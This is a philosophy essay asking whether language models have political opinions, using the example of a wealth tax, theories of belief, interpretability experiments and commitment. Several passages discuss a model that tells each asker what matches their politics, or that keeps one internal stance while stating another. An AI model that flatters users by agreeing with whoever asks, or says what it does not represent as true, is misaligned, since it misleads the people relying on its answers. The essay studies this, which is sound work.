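Davidson's interpreter worked only from behaviour. David Lewis imagined the same project for a man called Karl, but let the interpreter use every physical fact about him. Representationalists go further and hold that belief consists partly of facts about the believer's internal workings. As Smith and colleagues describe the view, a believer must have some internal structure that reflects what it believes, such as a sentence in a language of thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold this view.

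To count as a belief, the structure also has to play the right role. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, claims and attitudes to claims. A model might represent the concept of a wealth tax without representing any claim about it. If it does represent the claim that the government should introduce one, its attitude to that claim could be belief, desire or supposition. The political directions that researchers have found inside models may represent only other people's opinions.

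Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgements. People who are asleep still believe that Paris is the capital of France, without thinking about it. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode standing beliefs and its activations would encode active judgements. The model has the same weights for both of our askers, but different activations. Its conflicting answers therefore show that it made different judgements or reported them differently, but they don't show whether the weights encode a standing opinion.

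Researchers could help decide this with an experiment. They would first have to find an internal state that represents support for the tax and affects what the model does by default, then check that state while the model tells a conservative that it opposes the tax. If the state stays the same, the model seems to be keeping its opinion and saying something else. If the state reverses, more than the model's words has changed. If no such state exists, a representationalist should conclude that the model has no opinion on the tax.

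Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure hardly changed what it represented as true, while Kozlowski and colleagues found large changes on contested political claims. Neither study changed who was asking while keeping everything else the same.

Opinions would be easier to assess in the agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, which store observations and goals as sentences in a memory file and consult the file when they plan. In one simulated town, an agent whose description included a plan for a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents. If such an agent's file contained the sentence "a wealth tax would be good for this town", and the agent relied on it when deciding how to vote, it would have the kind of internal state that representationalists look for. Ordinary chatbots with memory mostly store notes about the user, which play a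 different role.

Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Requiring both is demanding, but it avoids the mistake of treating all information inside a model, or every regular pattern in its answers, as an opinion.

### Is a conditional disposition an opinion?

The best argument for treating our model's rule as an opinion-like trait is that people's opinions also depend on context. Many Americans in the Cold War experiment wanted to admit communist reporters only if American reporters could work in Russia, and ambivalent people often give whichever side of their view an earlier question has brought to mind. We don't conclude that these people have no opinions. If our model's answers follow a rule that holds on new topics and lets us predict what the model will do, the rule is at least as stable as many human attitudes.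 A dispositionalist in particular has no obvious reason to accept only dispositions to give everyone the same answer.

But in the reporters example, the condition is a reason for the answer. Whether Russia admits American reporters bears on whether it would be fair to admit Russian ones, whereas the asker's party has no bearing on whether a wealth tax is a good idea. A shop assistant who praises every coat a customer tries on also has a stable disposition. We could predict the praise perfectly without learning which coats the assistant likes.

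One could reply that who is asking sometimes matters. A good adviser who is asked which party to vote for will consider the person's values, and could honestly give a socialist and a libertarian different answers. Our model may treat every political question as a request for advice, which would justify some of its behaviour, but not its answer to a user who says "I want your view", as the askers in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment did.

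I think the coat example shows decisively that the rule of agreeing with the asker is a real trait, like tact, but not an opinion about taxes. Still, a tactful person usually has views of their own, and so may a model that gives the same left-leaning answer to retirees, students and anonymous users. The default answers are therefore better evidence of an opinion than the rule is, particularly if the same lean appears in tasks where there is nobody to please.

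### Does an opinion require commitment?

Some critics would reject all of this because they think a model never means what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. If they are right, a model expresses no opinion when it writes "I support a wealth tax", however often it writes it.

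An interpretationist would dispute their claim about intentions, because on that theory a model has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. This repeats the disagreement about belief, and more survey data won't resolve it. Their argument also has little effect on practical concerns about bias, because a reader can find a paragraph persuasive even if it is meaningless.

Shanahan raises a different worry in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water, so it can't take full part in the human practice of checking what is true. He thinks the word "belief" gradually requires less caution as systems gain cameras and the ability to act. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) makes the same point about systems that can consult the outside world. Current chatbots can often do this in part by searching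 the web. The worry also seems weaker for political questions than for physical ones, because few voters have observed the effects of a wealth tax, and most rely on what others have written, as a model does.

People have opinions about foreign elections and ancient wars that will never affect them, so having something at stake isn't necessary for having an opinion. This answers another version of the objection, that a model can't have an opinion about a tax because it will never pay it or use the services it funds. Having something at stake probably does make people think harder about an opinion and hold on to it.

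The requirement that an opinion involve commitment is harder to dismiss. A person who publicly supports a tax can expect others to hold them to it, and will have to defend the view or admit to a change of mind. A model without memory can answer for what it wrote earlier in the same conversation but not for what it told someone else yesterday, which fits the idea that the conversation thread holds the opinion. However, a strict requirement of commitment would also exclude many human opinions, such as a survey respondent's answer about the federal budget, which nobody holds them to.

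The most useful form of the objection, because researchers can test it, is that an opinion should respond to reasons. A model that supports the tax should become less confident when told that similar taxes raised very little money, but should not change its position when told that the user is a Republican. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since the models in Alali and colleagues' study didn't seem to weigh arguments carefully, although the arguments were weak. Many human partisans would also do badly on such a test.

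### Why some researchers write "manifested in"

Röttger and colleagues deliberately describe opinions as "manifested in" language models rather than speak of models "having" them. They did not want to encourage readers to see models as human-like, because doing so can lead to misplaced trust and because the models they tested behaved very differently from people. They mention that other researchers have made similar choices, using "reflected" and "represented".

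Researchers can report that a model's texts favour a wealth tax without deciding whether the weights, the conversation or the Assistant holds that opinion, or which theory of belief is correct.

The term "manifestation" isn't completely neutral, though, because it suggests that the text reveals an underlying opinion. If the model was only agreeing with a conservative user, the opinion in the text may be the user's. The term covers both a stance that a model takes with everyone and one that it takes only with Republicans, so a researcher who uses it still has to specify who was asking.
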